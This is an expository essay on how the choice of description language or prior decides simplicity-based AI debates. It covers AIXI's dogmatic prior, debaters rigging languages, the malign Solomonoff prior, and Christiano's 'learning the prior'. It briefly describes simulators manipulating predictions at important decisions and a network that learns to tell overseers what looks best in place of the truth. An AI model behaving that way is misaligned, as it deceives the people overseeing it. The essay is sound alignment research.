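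For any policy that a computer can follow, even "do nothing", Leike and Hutter construct a universal prior, which they call the dogmatic prior, that makes AIXI follow it. Half of the weight goes to an environment in which everything proceeds normally as long as the agent obeys the policy, but any deviation leads to "hell", where the reward is 0 forever. An ordinary universal prior gets a weight of ε/2, for a small number ε. As long as the agent obeys, both make the same predictions, so no observation can shift belief from one to the other. With ε = 0.01, the agent remains about 99% sure that disobedience leads to hell. It therefore expects a reward of less than 0.01 from deviating, and it obeys as long as it expects more than that from the policy.

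AIXI can therefore do worse than random guessing. Suppose it earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy gets only every third bit right. AIXI then averages 1/3 per bit, while random guessing would average 1/2. After six million bits, it has made about a million fewer correct predictions than random guessing would have, and the shortfall keeps growing. An agent that cares only about the next reward avoids this problem, because hell affects only later rewards.

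A different construction makes AIXI indifferent. Suppose only rewards from the first m steps count, and the agent chooses between two actions at each step. Leike and Hutter build a machine on which every program begins with m arbitrary bits, and each bit determines whether the action at that step is reversed. All combinations of these bits are equally likely, so the agent's expected reward is the same whatever it does, and every policy is optimal. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a third case, the Gödel prior, which stops a version of AIXI with limited computing resources from taking any action.

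The problem is that AIXI doesn't explore enough. It learns to predict the results of its actions, but it need not learn what would have happened if it had acted differently. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that good exploration can ease the problem, for example by having the agent act on a hypothesis drawn at random according to its current beliefs. Leike and Hutter warn that exploring enough to guarantee learning can require actions that the agent considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. A commenter in the forum discussion *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid* suggests that an operator could instead force the agent through a long learning phase so that it learns that disobedience does not lead to hell.

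A debate can have the same problem when its verdict determines what anyone observes next. If the judge sides with Bob and the operators replace the sensor on day 60, nobody will see the reading that could have shown that the judge was wrong.

### Picking the language after the hypotheses

Bob can define a simpler language than P and Q require. In this language, C, a program that starts with 1 produces the predictions of his hypothesis, and a program that starts with 0 runs the rest of its bits as an ordinary A-program. His hypothesis takes 1 bit and Alice's takes 9, so he leads by 8 bits, or 256 to 1.

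Bob can truthfully defend C by saying that it is universal and that no hypothesis is more than one bit longer in C than in A. But these statements concern only c(C,A), the constant for running A-programs in C. An interpreter for C written in A has to contain Bob's hypothesis, which takes 20 bits in A, so c(A,C) is at least 19. A judge who wants to know what Bob has hidden in C should therefore ask him to write out its interpreter in A, though Bob can fairly ask what is hidden in A.

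This trick works for any odds a debater wants. In *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) start with any set of weights that gives every computable hypothesis some positive probability and that a program can approximate from below. They assign each hypothesis code words whose weights add up to its intended probability, then build a universal machine that reads a code word and runs the corresponding hypothesis. The Solomonoff prior on this machine has exactly the weights they started with. Choosing the machine therefore amounts to choosing the prior, and if Bob wants his hypothesis to have a prior of about 1/2, there is a universal machine that gives it one.

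Because of this freedom, it matters when the debaters choose their languages. If Bob had to name his on day 1, he could have chosen from a thousand languages like B, one for each switch date up to day 1,000, and that choice takes about 10 bits. By choosing after day 60, Bob puts this information into the language, so program length doesn't count it. Alice may be doing the same thing less obviously, since she also proposed her language after hearing both hypotheses. The judge cannot tell from her lead alone whether A is a sensible language or one she chose because it favors her hypothesis.

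An opponent can expose a crude version of this manoeuvre by pointing to the date in the definition of P. Bob will answer that 0 needs a date when defined in terms of P and Q, and the debate reaches Goodman's deadlock. Fixing the language before anyone states a hypothesis would prevent this, but someone would still have to choose the language.

### How Alice can answer

Alice could accept that simplicity is relative to a language, as Leike and Hutter do for AIXI, which they call a relative theory. People who treat priors as personal opinions lose little by accepting this, since Wood and colleagues' result lets them express their opinion as a choice of machine. Alice's claim then becomes "in language A, my program is 12 bits shorter". A judge can check this for the programs being compared, and if the judge already has reasons to use A, the odds of 4096 to 1 follow. But Bob makes no mistake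 by rejecting A, and Alice cannot use the bit count to persuade him. She has a stronger argument if she can show that her program is shorter in every language Bob was willing to use before he heard her hypothesis.

One could also argue that some languages are objectively better than others. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) observes that if people regarded one model of computation as canonical, they could use the complexity it gives and ignore the constant. But there are many candidates, including Turing machines, cellular automata and systems of equations. Choosing the simplest of them requires a measure of simplicity, which is what the choice was supposed to provide. Goertzel (2020), in *Grounding Occam's Razor in a Formal Theory of Simplicity*, calls this a regress. One way out is to base the choice on physics, for instance by counting the energy needed to run a program.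 Goertzel replies that if scientists choose their physical theories partly for simplicity, the regress starts again.

Attempts to settle the choice mathematically have not worked either. Markus Müller (2010) looked for a natural ranking by imagining a process that moves from one universal machine to another, with shorter translations more likely. If the process had settled into a stable pattern, the machines it visited most could have been considered natural. Leike and Hutter report that no stable pattern exists. Restricting the choice to machines that meet Solomonoff's strict definition of universality, which requires that a fixed prefix be enough to imitate any other machine, also does not help. Bauwens and colleagues prove that these machines have the same complexity functions as the machines Kolmogorov's looser definition allows.

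A more modest rule is to require a short interpreter in some reference language. This limits cheating, because B can shorten a hypothesis relative to A by at most c(A,B) bits. If Bob presents a million-bit hypothesis as an 8-bit program, his interpreter has to be about a million bits long, and the judge would notice. But the trick in the sensor debate needs only 12 bits, which would be easy to hide in an interpreter of several hundred bits. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior also easily passes half of the test. With ε = 1/1000, simulating the reference machine on the bad one takes only 10 extra bits. The length of the interpreter in the other direction depends mostly on how complicated the policy is, and "do nothing" is simple. Leike and Hutter add that the rule only moves the problem to the choice of reference machine.

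Alice's remaining option is to deny that the choice of language matters. She can appeal to convergence in the long run, but Neth notes that this does not resolve short-run disagreements, and the judge must decide about day 61. Programmers might also say that any sufficiently complex hypothesis has roughly the same complexity in every language. Goertzel replies that what counts as sufficiently complex depends on the languages being compared.

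Even so, this answer is right for some disputes. Suppose Bob's hypothesis includes a table of 10,000 unexplained exceptions, which adds 10,000 bits that no acceptable language can avoid, and Alice's hypothesis needs no table. If the debaters consider only languages that translate into one another with interpreters of under 1,000 bits each way, the gap can shrink by at most 2,000 bits. Alice leads by at least 8,000 bits in all of these languages, so the debaters need not argue about which to use. In the sensor example, the two interpreters would have to total less than 12 bits, but building a single date into the language is enough to bring the total to 24.

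## Ways to agree on a language before the debate

Alice and Bob could not argue about the language if the judge had settled it in advance. Several rules could settle it, but each leaves something open, and a debater who knows the rule will exploit that.

### Committing to a language early

The judge could name the language before the debaters know the question. Bob then can't build day 60 into a primitive, because he doesn't yet know that day 60 will matter. If the judge names language A on day 1, Alice wins the sensor debate by 12 bits.

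*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example of what this rule prevents. An unknown function f is defined on the numbers 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps around at 19 as a clock's does at 12, and f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. The straight line f(x) = x fits these points and predicts f(0) = 0. The cubic f(x) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 also fits them, but predicts f(0) = 9. A statistician might prefer the line because there are only 361 straight lines, against 130,321 formulas with powers up to x³, so a line is less likely to fit by luck. The same argument supports the cubic if it is grouped instead with the 361 formulas that begin with x³ − 4x².

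That family looks like cheating because its first two terms come from the cubic that fits the data, but Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the two families are formally symmetric. Committing to a family before seeing the data breaks the symmetry. There are 361 such families, one for each choice of the first two coefficients, so a debater who picks one after seeing the data leaves about 8.5 bits out of the description length.

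The rule does not stop a debater from fitting the hypothesis to the language. Suppose the question is whether the sensor will switch at some point in the next year. Once Bob knows the language, he can search the 365 possible dates for the one with the shortest description. Debaters who train on thousands of games in one language would learn many such shortcuts. The judge can limit this kind of fitting by asking about a particular reading, such as day 61.

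The judge also has to choose a language without knowing the subject, and no language suits every subject. *Universal Induction with Varying Sets of Combinators* (Potapov and Rodionov, 2013) describes a search for short programs in combinatory logic, where a program consists of a few basic operations applied to one another. For an endless string of 0s, the search with two operations succeeded in only about 27% of runs, and the programs it found had nine symbols. With four more operations, it found a five-symbol program every time, even from a shorter sample. But the extra operations mean that each symbol takes 3 bits instead of 2, so the program shrinks only from 18 bits to 15, ignoring brackets. The best set of operations depended on the task.

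Potapov and Rodionov suggest that an expression that keeps recurring in solutions could become a new basic operation. A judge could do this between debates, adding an operation only after debaters had needed it in several earlier ones. This is a sensible way to improve a language, but it assumes that future questions will resemble past ones. Ebtekar and colleagues show by counting that even completely solving past problems leaves every possible solution to the next problem equally open. Bob can therefore reject the language's track record as evidence without contradicting himself.

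### Charging for the interpreter

Under a more permissive rule, the debaters may use any language, but each must add the length of the language's interpreter to the length of the program. Bob's program takes 8 bits in language B. An interpreter for B written in A takes at least 12 bits, so his total is at least 20 bits, no shorter than the 20 bits his program takes in A.

The same holds for every language, because an interpreter followed by a program is itself an A-program. Debaters can write in any notation, but the verdict still depends on A. If the judge asked for interpreters written in B, the extra 12 bits would count against Alice and Bob would win. As Leike and Hutter observed, someone still has to choose the reference machine under this rule.

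The judge might try to spot a rigged language by comparing how many extra bits it takes to translate in each direction. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* describes an extreme version of language C, which gave Bob's hypothesis a one-bit program. Let s be the record of a million coin tosses, which has a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000) on an ordinary universal machine, U_nice. A second machine, U_bad, gives s a one-bit program and otherwise imitates U_nice, so it assigns s a probability of more than 1/2. U_bad needs one extra bit to imitate U_nice, while U_nice needs about a million to imitate U_bad.

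The test would catch U_bad but not language B, because A and B are mirror images and a translator from A to B is about as long as one from B to A.

### Requiring a margin

The judge could declare a winner only when the gap in length is too large for a change of language to reverse. *Realism about the external world* (2026) uses the strictest version of this rule, in which a theory predicts only what holds for every choice of universal machine. This works for statements about the long run but not for a single comparison, because someone can build a machine like U_bad to reverse any gap, however large.

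The judge needs a list of admissible languages. If the list contains A and B, the translation constants add up to at least 24 bits, and Alice's lead of 12 bits counts as a draw. The judge could also skip the constants and compare the two hypotheses in every language on the list. Goertzel proposes something similar, which is to use several measures of simplicity at once and keep every hypothesis that no rival beats overall. Alice's hypothesis takes 8 bits in A and 20 in B, while Bob's takes 20 in A and 8 in B, so the judge would keep both.

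A debater who expects to lose will want a long list, because Bob needs only one language like B on it to turn his defeat into a draw. If a draw counts as half a win, debaters in training will learn to propose strange languages whenever they are behind. The rule is still useful when a judge can leave a question open, since after a draw the judge knows to look for other evidence, such as the reading on day 61.

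### Looking for a canonical machine

Rathmanner and Hutter say that the Turing machine makes an "essentially objective" measure of simplicity possible, but they also note that there are infinitely many universal machines. If one of these were the natural choice, the judge could use it.

Müller's search for one used a random walk from machine to machine. Give a universal machine U a single bit, say 1, and consider what it would do with the rest of its input. If U(1y) = V(y) for every y, the bit has turned U into V. Now supply random bits one at a time and follow the changes, always staying among universal machines. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, the share of time it spent at each machine, μ(U), would give a probability for any output s that depends on no single machine:

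P(s) = Σ μ(U) × P_U(s),

where P_U(s) is the probability that U prints s when its program is random.

To prove that the walk never settles, Müller constructs a chain of universal machines M1, M2, M3 and so on. Machine M_i reads i bits. If they are all 0 it turns into an ordinary universal machine, and otherwise it turns into the next machine in the chain. The chance of leaving the chain is 1/2 at the first machine, 1/4 at the second and 1/8 at the third, so the chance of never leaving is

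(1 − 1/2) × (1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/8) × … ≈ 0.289.

A walk that starts at M1 therefore has at least a 29% chance of never returning. Because every universal machine can reach every other, this makes the long-run share of each machine zero.

Some smaller sets of machines do have a stable pattern, but no such set is the natural one. Müller shows that if you relabel the outputs of every machine in a well-behaved set, using any one-to-one relabelling that a computer can carry out, you get another well-behaved set in which the new labels have the probabilities of the old ones. In the sensor example, a relabelling that flips every reading after day 60 swaps Alice's sequence with Bob's. So for every well-behaved set that favours Alice, there is another that favours Bob by the same amount.

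Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail, because this freedom to rename things will affect each one. The theorems cover only one kind of attempt, so the broader conclusion depends on treating all relabellings as equally legitimate. That seems right for some objects. For example, a description of a gas can list its particles' positions before or after their velocities, and neither order is more natural. But if the object is a display that shows a 0, Alice can reasonably deny that all relabellings are equally legitimate.

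In *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, Özkural (2015) takes the missing standard from physics, using the universe as the reference machine. The complexity of a message is then the volume V of the smallest physical device that can emit it, and the prior of a device is proportional to e^(−λV). This favours Alice, because a device that switches after day 60 has to count to 60, which takes six bits of memory. But the size of her lead depends on λ. Özkural calls λ = 1 unbiased but says physical reasons may favour a smaller value. There are also six alternative measures based on energy or on energy multiplied by time, and nobody knows how to find the smallest device.

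A machine without built-in preferences also contains no knowledge. Özkural reports that Solomonoff found an objective machine and dismissed it for this reason. Özkural proposes keeping the objective machine and adding a separate memory that contains what people already know.

### A small machine with a shared store of knowledge

Ebtekar and colleagues work out this arrangement in detail. They start with a reference computer U and add a store q, perhaps a snapshot of the World Wide Web, which U can consult while it runs a program. They call the combination, written U^q, an information vantage point. A program can then be short because the information it needs is easy to find. For example, someone who has a copy of *Hamlet* can specify the whole play with "Text of Hamlet".

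The theory uses three quantities:

- M^q(x) is the probability that U^q prints an output beginning with x when fair coin tosses supply its program. This is the Solomonoff prior with access to the store.
- KM^q(x) = −log2 M^q(x) is the corresponding length in bits.
- MI^q(p : x) = KM^q(x) − KM^(p,q)(x) is the number of bits that access to p saves in describing x, for someone who already has the store.

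Their main theorem compares M^q with any rival predictor whose code is p. On any data x,

loss of M^q − loss of p ≤ MI^q(p : x) + constant,

where the loss is the prediction loss in bits and the constant depends only on U. A rival can therefore beat M^q by a wide margin only if its code contains information about the data that the store lacks. A second theorem says that nobody can manufacture such information. If a program of r bits produces p from the store and some random bits, the average value of MI^q(p : x) is at most r plus a constant.

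Suppose the sensor reads 1 on day 61. Bob's program predicted this and M^q did not, so the theorem implies that his code contained information about the reading. The judge can't tell from the theorem whether Bob had inside knowledge or made a lucky guess. The constants also matter, because a constant of even 12 bits would equal Alice's whole lead, although Ebtekar and colleagues note that one can choose U to keep the constants low.

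The debaters can put their favourite languages in the store and point to them. In one scheme that Ebtekar and colleagues mention, pointing to item n takes 2⌊log2 n⌋ + 1 bits, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Suppose language A is item 1. Ignoring the fixed overhead that both debaters share, Alice needs 1 + 8 = 9 bits, and Bob needs at most 1 + 20 = 21 because he can also use A. Alice's lead then depends on where the store lists B.

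| Position of B in the store | Bits to point to B | Bob's shortest total | Alice's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 11 | 2 bits |
| 10 | 7 | 15 | 6 bits |
| 64 | 13 | 21 | 12 bits |
| 1,000 | 19 | 21 (using A) | 12 bits |

If B came first and A second, Bob would lead by 2 bits. Ebtekar and colleagues grant that one can build any finite store into a new universal machine, so choosing a store amounts to choosing a machine. But people can discuss whether the sensor's manual belongs in the store much more easily than the merits of two Turing machines. If the manual mentions a 60-day trial licence, there is a good reason for Bob's hypothesis to become short.

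The judge would need to use a snapshot dated before the first reading and exclude the debaters' own writing from it. Even then, a debater with earlier access to the web could have planted useful material there.

The prediction also depends on whether the judge treats the readings as data to predict or puts them in the store. If the judge treats all 60 as data to predict, the probability of a 1 on the next day tends to zero as the run of 0s grows. If the judge puts them in the store and starts the prediction afresh on day 61, Ebtekar and colleagues show that this probability stays above some fixed level, however many 0s the store contains. Bob's program was long because it had to specify a date, but in a task that begins on day 61, a program can print 1 immediately without specifying one.

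### The malign-prior argument

All the rules so far can use the Solomonoff prior once someone has chosen a machine. In 2016 Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of AI debate, argued that this prior may be "malign", meaning that agents with their own goals could control some of its predictions.

Xu (2020) argues in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* that the prior gives considerable weight to short programs that simulate whole universes, because it penalises long programs but not slow ones. Some of these universes would develop intelligent life, whose members might work out that someone elsewhere uses the prior to make decisions and that their own behaviour affects its predictions. They could then simulate that person's world, keep the predictions correct for a long time, and change them when an important decision depends on the answer. The program that simulates their universe would not need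 extra bits to specify the betrayal, because they would think of it themselves.

Xu estimates that such a universe might take 10 to 1,000 bytes to specify, compared with at least a million bytes for the observations behind an important decision. The inhabitants could also concentrate on users whose machine gives the inhabitants' universe a short description. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes would use such a machine, so the inhabitants could focus their efforts by the same factor, which is worth 20 to 30 bits. Ignoring unimportant decisions adds about 10 more. These are guesses, but an advantage of that size would easily outweigh Alice's 12 bits.

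Critics reply that the inhabitants may be unable to control the parts of their universe that a short program would read, or that the simulations may take more resources than the influence is worth. Groups with opposite aims may also cancel out each other's influence. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* argues that no program can compute the prior, so agents inside a program cannot strictly use it or simulate someone who does.

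Wyeth once rejected Christiano's malign prior argument but, in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), finds no obvious logical flaw in it. For Wyeth, the crux is which of two programs is shorter. A program for the ordinary world has to specify where in that world the observations come from. A program for the simulators' world has to specify that world's laws, but its inhabitants would care mainly about decision makers, so the description of the location can be much shorter. The argument still requires a simple universe that evolves life fairly quickly, has enormous computing power, and contains beings who want to influence other universes. Wyeth guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

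A debate is less exposed than a predictor that sums over every program, because the judge compares only programs the debaters have shown. The judge can also limit how long a program may run. A commenter on Wyeth's post favours such limits, but others object that they would exclude the true laws of physics, which take too much computation to simulate. They add that a bound on total error still allows one well-timed false prediction. Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, suggests that the problem extends beyond this prior. Any reasoner who thinks simulations of its situation are easy to run and common may conclude that it is in one, and start worrying about what the simulators want. If so, a better description language would not help.

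### Codes for a stated class of models

Statisticians often avoid universal machines altogether by agreeing on a limited class of models, such as all coins with a fixed bias. The normalised maximum likelihood code, which Yuri Shtarkov proposed in 1987, then gives a length that does not depend on how anyone writes the models down:

P_NML(x) = P(x | the model that fits x best) / Σ_y P(y | the model that fits y best).

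The sum covers every data set y that could have occurred. Its logarithm is the penalty for flexibility, because a class that can fit many different data sets has a large sum. For 60 tosses of a coin of unknown bias, the sum is about 10.4 and the penalty is 3.4 bits. Nobody has to decide how many digits of the bias to write. The code also minimizes its worst-case excess length over the best-fitting model.

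In the sensor example, suppose Alice's class contains only "always 0" and Bob's contains "0 through day s, then 1" for every s. Alice's class fits one sequence of 60 readings, so it takes 0 bits. Bob's class fits 60 sequences, so it takes log2 60, or 5.9 bits. To get odds for day 61, the judge can give the two classes equal weight and apply the code to 61 days. Bob's class then fits 61 sequences, only one of which has its first 1 on day 61, and the odds for another 0 are 62 to 1.

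The result depends on how many days the debaters agree to consider. Over a full year, the same calculation gives odds of 670 to 1 for another 0 on day 61, because Bob's class spreads its probability over more future dates. Bob does even better if the judge lets him define his own class. A class that contains only "0 through day 60, then 1" fits a single sequence and adds nothing to the description length, so he ties with Alice. This is the same problem as with the x³ − 4x² family. The code removes the dependence on language within a class, but the judge still has to fix the list of classes and their weights before seeing the data.

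People may already agree on a suitable class for well-studied problems, such as the bias of a coin, but they probably won't for a dispute between two unusual explanations.

### A language model's code length

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, so prequential coding can use it to encode hypotheses written in ordinary English. A hypothesis's code length is the model's total prediction loss on its text. The judge could fix one model and compare the two hypotheses' code lengths under it. In the terms of Ebtekar and colleagues, the model's weights would be part of the shared store.

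Ebtekar and colleagues review some evidence that neural networks are biased toward simplicity, though they call it preliminary. In 2024 Buzaglo and colleagues proved that a wide network with random weights is disproportionately likely to compute a function that a much narrower network could also compute. Wan and Mei argued in 2025 that the way language models learn from a prompt resembles Solomonoff induction. Other groups have trained networks to approximate Solomonoff induction directly, using data from random programs, and in 2026 Cowsik and colleagues extended this by letting the program generator evolve alongside the network. In the same year Shaw and colleagues trained a network to approximate minimum description length. It is still an open question whether the bias extends to all short programs.

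In a debate, the main problem with these lengths is that they measure familiarity. A model that has memorised *Hamlet* needs very few bits for the whole play once it has recognised the opening, while ten random letters take about 47 bits. A popular false claim can therefore have a shorter description than an unfamiliar true one. Sometimes familiarity is good evidence, as when many devices do stop working after 60 days. But people write more about sensors that fail than about sensors that go on reading 0, so a model trained on their writing may overrate Bob's hypothesis.

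Two sentences with the same meaning can also differ by many bits, so a debater can try thousands of paraphrases and submit the one that takes the fewest bits. A debater trained from the same model that the judge's code is based on would be especially good at this. The judge could require both debaters to fill in the same template, for example "The sensor reads 0 through day __ and __ afterwards", and count only the words that differ. This would prevent most of the paraphrasing but force Alice to state her hypothesis in a form that suits Bob's.

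The judge also can't make up for these faults by counting the interpreter's length or by requiring the winning description to be shorter by some margin. A model with seven billion parameters of 16 bits each takes 112 billion bits to write down. If both debaters use the same model, adding its length to both totals doesn't change the difference between them. If the margin had to cover the full length of a translator between this model and a small machine, no dispute about simplicity would produce a winner.

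Training also leaves the model's preferences uncertain on unfamiliar questions. Ebtekar and colleagues adapt Goodman's riddle by defining "saferous" as safe while some condition from training holds, and dangerous otherwise. Every safe answer in training is also saferous, so nobody can tell from the training data which of the two a model has learned. Similarly, a model may rank "always 0" as simpler than "0 through day 60, then 1" in every case its developers tested but reverse the order on a new subject. The judge would see only the two numbers and could not tell from them that the order had changed.

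## Using the human judge's own sense of simplicity

The judge could also rely on a person's sense of what is plausible instead of looking for a neutral language. Most people who see sixty 0s expect another 0, without needing a universal machine. In 2020 Christiano proposed using such human judgments as the prior, even for problems with far more data than anyone could read. The person's judgment then plays the role of the description language. Whether that helps depends on how well people judge simplicity, which psychologists have tested.

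### Learning the prior

Christiano called the proposal "learning the prior". It addresses the problem behind the "saferous" example, which is that training data may not determine which rule a neural network learns. The rule then depends on the network's design and on how developers train it, which together act as a prior that nobody chose. *Notes on Learning the Prior* describes one way this could go wrong. On questions that nobody can check, "give the answer that would look best to the people in charge" may be a simpler rule than "give the true answer", so a network that favours simple rules could learn the first one.

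Let D be a set of questions x with known answers y, and let D′ be a set of new questions. If D were small, a person could read all of it and use what they learned to answer the questions in D′. When D is too large for that, Christiano replaces it with a background text, z, which the person can take as given. For a forecasting problem, z might be a few pages on how to extrapolate trends, with estimates of some important quantities. The method has four steps.

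1. People say how plausible different texts are before seeing D. This gives Prior(z).
2. People assume that a text z is true and say how likely each answer in D is. This gives P(y | x, z).
3. Networks learn to imitate both kinds of judgment, and a computer searches for the text with the highest score:

   log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z), where the sum runs over all of D.

4. People use the winning text to answer a random sample of the questions in D′. Another network learns from their answers and handles the remaining questions.

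Nobody has to think about more than one question at a time. Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano at OpenAI, wrote a simplified version and called it imitative generalisation. In it, people do the generalising from D to D′, and the network only imitates them on questions from the same pool.

As *Notes on Learning the Prior* shows, the winning text is the one a person would find most probable if they could take all of D into account. Reversing the sign of the score and using logarithms to base 2 turns it into a two-part code:

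total length = −log2 Prior(z) + Σ −log2 P(y | x, z).

A text that people find implausible takes many bits to state, even if it has few words. In a reply to a reader, Christiano compared this to algorithmic information theory, with an AI-assisted person as the programming language and z as the program.

Christiano also wanted z to be able to express uncertainty. In that case its cost is the number of bits by which it narrows down what people believed before:

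cost of z = Σ z(h) × log2( z(h) / prior(h) ),

where z(h) is the probability that the text gives to hypothesis h. Suppose people think that the average number of people each case of a disease infects could equally well be anything from 0 to 8. A text that puts it between 2 and 3 leaves an eighth of the range and costs 3 bits. A text that puts it between 2.3 and 2.4 costs 6.3 bits. This settles how precisely to write a parameter, because extra precision has a cost and has to earn it back through better predictions.

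### Huskies on snow

Barnes illustrates the method with photographs of dogs. The people labeling the photos know what a dog is but can't name every breed. Every husky in D happens to be on snow. Suppose also that no other dog in D is. In D′, some huskies are on grass. The labels in D fit both the rule "a husky is a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog" and the rule "a photo shows a husky if its lower half is mostly white".

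The snow rule is short for a program that starts from pixels, because it only adds up the brightness of the lower half of the image and compares the total with a threshold. The dog rule is long, because the program must first define fur, ears and the outline of an animal. A network biased toward rules that are short in pixels may therefore adopt the snow rule and mislabel a husky on grass. People already have the concepts "dog", "fluffy" and "wolf", so the dog rule is short for them, and it works just as well on grass.

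If people find the dog rule a thousand times more plausible, it wins by 10 bits. Three huskies on grass in D would also have put the dog rule ahead. If the dog rule gave the right label a probability of 0.95 each time and the snow rule gave it 0.05, the dog rule would have led by 12.7 bits.

The length of a rule depends on what the person following it can already do. Barnes imagines a blind person trying to label the photos from written instructions, which would have to explain how to find edges and shapes pixel by pixel and would be extremely long. The dog rule is short only for people who can see, because their eyes and brains already find the edges and shapes, and the rule's length doesn't include that processing.

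The snow example may not be about simplicity. Both rules fit into a short English sentence, so counting words would hardly separate them. People reject the snow rule because they know that a breed's name refers to the dog, not the ground under it. Prior(z) measures how plausible a text seems, which depends partly on knowledge of the world. A judge who has dealt with trial licences will find Bob's switch after day 60 more plausible than a judge who hasn't, even though both judges are comparing the same two hypotheses.

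### Whether people can supply the prior

One reader asked Christiano whether this only moves the problem to the network that imitates people, since that network has a strange prior too. Christiano replied that this network learns from a random sample of the questions it will later answer, and that networks are reliable in that situation. Another reader pointed out that a random sample guarantees good behaviour only on average. Suppose people answer N questions and the network then answers 10N more. A network that gives a disastrous answer once in every 10N questions has about a 90% chance of showing no fault during training and a 63% chance of at least one disaster afterwards. Christiano agreed and treats such rare failures as a separate problem.

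A network could also memorise facts about D, so that z would not have to include them and they would go uncounted, much as Bob's language C hid his hypothesis in its interpreter. The method prevents this by rewarding the predicting network for matching what a person who had read z would say, and never for being right about D. A fact about D can therefore help only if it is in z or people already know it.

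A commenter on Barnes's post objected that people are very bad at assigning priors, even to fairly simple statements, and that this is the main reason we need science. Barnes accepted that people aren't especially good at it but replied that nobody has anything better than the best judgment of a person with AI assistance. If such people came to think a neural network's prior was better than their own, they could adopt it. Barnes also thinks science is mostly about collecting data and checking how well theories predict them, but that scientists still need a prior to choose among the theories that fit, and they prefer simple and elegant ones.

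This is a good reason to use human priors when the alternative is a prior that nobody chose, but it doesn't show that they are accurate enough for a particular dispute. People can switch to a better prior only if they can recognise one, which takes some of the judgment that the commenter doubted.

The commenter also worried about texts that make many claims. The claims may interact, so multiplying their individual probabilities would not give the probability of the whole text. Barnes answered that people would only need to say whether a change makes the text more or less plausible, perhaps with the help of a debate, but was unsure how serious the difficulty is. A judge in a debate needs only this kind of comparison, because Alice and Bob are arguing about the ratio of two priors.

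Nobody knows yet what z should look like for a hard problem. To compete with an ordinary network, it has to contain everything useful that the network would have learned from D. Christiano first imagined something like a library, too long to write out, which another network would produce piece by piece on request. He later came to expect that z would instead have to resemble the structure of the ordinary network. Barnes suggests using a network with written labels, such as "neuron 327 indicates dog ears". People could then reject a network in which the snow detector activates the husky detector without any input from ear or fur detectors. *Notes on Learning the Prior* quotes Barnes as saying that none of the versions so far seems likely to work in practice.

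### One disease or two

If people are to act as the description language, it would help to know by how many bits they penalize complexity. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked students to imagine being doctors to an alien with sore minttels and purple spots. One disease always causes both symptoms, a second causes only sore minttels, and a third causes only purple spots. The students didn't know how common any of the diseases were, and 96% said that the first was the most satisfying explanation.

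They may have been guessing at probabilities. If each disease affects one alien in 15 and the diseases are independent, only one in 225 will have both Morad's and Humel. So Lombrozo told another 144 students how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. In one version, 50 had Tritchet's, 610 had Morad's and 620 had Humel. About 504 aliens should have both Morad's and Humel, which makes that explanation ten times as likely as Tritchet's. Even so, 39% of the students chose Tritchet's.

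In another experiment, students watched a series of aliens take tests for each disease instead of reading the totals. The table compares both groups with imaginary students who choose each explanation as often as it is true.

| Odds of one disease against two | Choices that match the odds | Students who read totals | Students who watched tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 1 | 94% | 94% | 96% |
| 9 to 10 | 47% | 89% | 59% |
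| 1 to 2 | 33% | 67% | 56% |
| 1 to 10 | 9% | 39% | 41% |

(The percentages are for students who chose the single disease.)

Lombrozo found that the students who read totals behaved, as a group, as if they had started with odds of about 4 to 1 for the single disease and then used the numbers correctly. Those odds equal a preference of about 2 bits, with an uncertainty range of about 1.2 to 2.6 bits. The students who watched the tests showed a preference closer to 1 bit.

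These are small numbers next to Alice's 12 bits. If the judge penalized Bob 2 bits for his extra complexity, Alice would lead by 4 to 1 rather than 4096 to 1. But the comparison is loose, because the calculation describes a group and assumes that people choose explanations in proportion to their probability. A mixture of students who always picked the single disease and students who did the arithmetic could produce similar percentages. Alice and Bob also don't disagree about the number of causes. *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching* divides simplicity into parsimony, which is the number of elements, and uniformity, which is how consistently they are related. Lombrozo varied parsimony, whereas Bob's hypothesis is mainly less uniform than Alice's.

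The 2 bits are also a mistake, at least if the students wanted the most probable explanation. The totals already determined how likely the two explanations were, so there was no need for a simplicity prior. People who knew the totals and still preferred the single disease were penalizing the second disease twice.

The students mostly stopped choosing Tritchet's when Lombrozo did the multiplication for them and told them how many aliens had both diseases. In a version where the pair of diseases was one and a half times as likely as Tritchet's, this reduced the share choosing Tritchet's from 61% to 17%. Asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one had less effect, and 46% still chose Tritchet's. The drop to 17% is fairly good news for debate, because Bob can do the multiplication and Alice can check it. But multiplying helps only where somebody has counted the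 cases. Nobody has recorded how often sensors like Alice and Bob's switch after exactly 60 days, so the judge has to fall back on a sense of simplicity.

### Which causes people count

A cause can itself have a cause, and it isn't obvious whether both should count against an explanation. In *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, Pacer and Lombrozo compared two measures of simplicity, the number of causes an explanation mentions and the number it leaves unexplained.

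In their first experiment, one group of people learned that Treda's symptoms appear only when an alien has both Tritchet's disease and Morad's disease. An alien can develop these independently or get both from Hummel's disease. The explanation that Hummel's caused the other two mentions three diseases but leaves only Hummel's unexplained, while the explanation that Treda developed Tritchet's and Morad's independently mentions two and leaves both unexplained. The explanation with three diseases received 83% of the choices.

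For another group, Tritchet's disease alone caused the symptoms, and Hummel's was one possible cause of Tritchet's. Here, including Hummel's added a disease without reducing the number of unexplained causes, and 44% included it. If people had been counting every cause, they should have left Hummel's out in both versions. Only 36 people took part, but a second experiment gave similar results with 291 people, who also saw which diseases each of 120 aliens had. They behaved as if they gave the explanation with fewer unexplained causes a prior of about 0.69, an advantage of a little over 1 bit.

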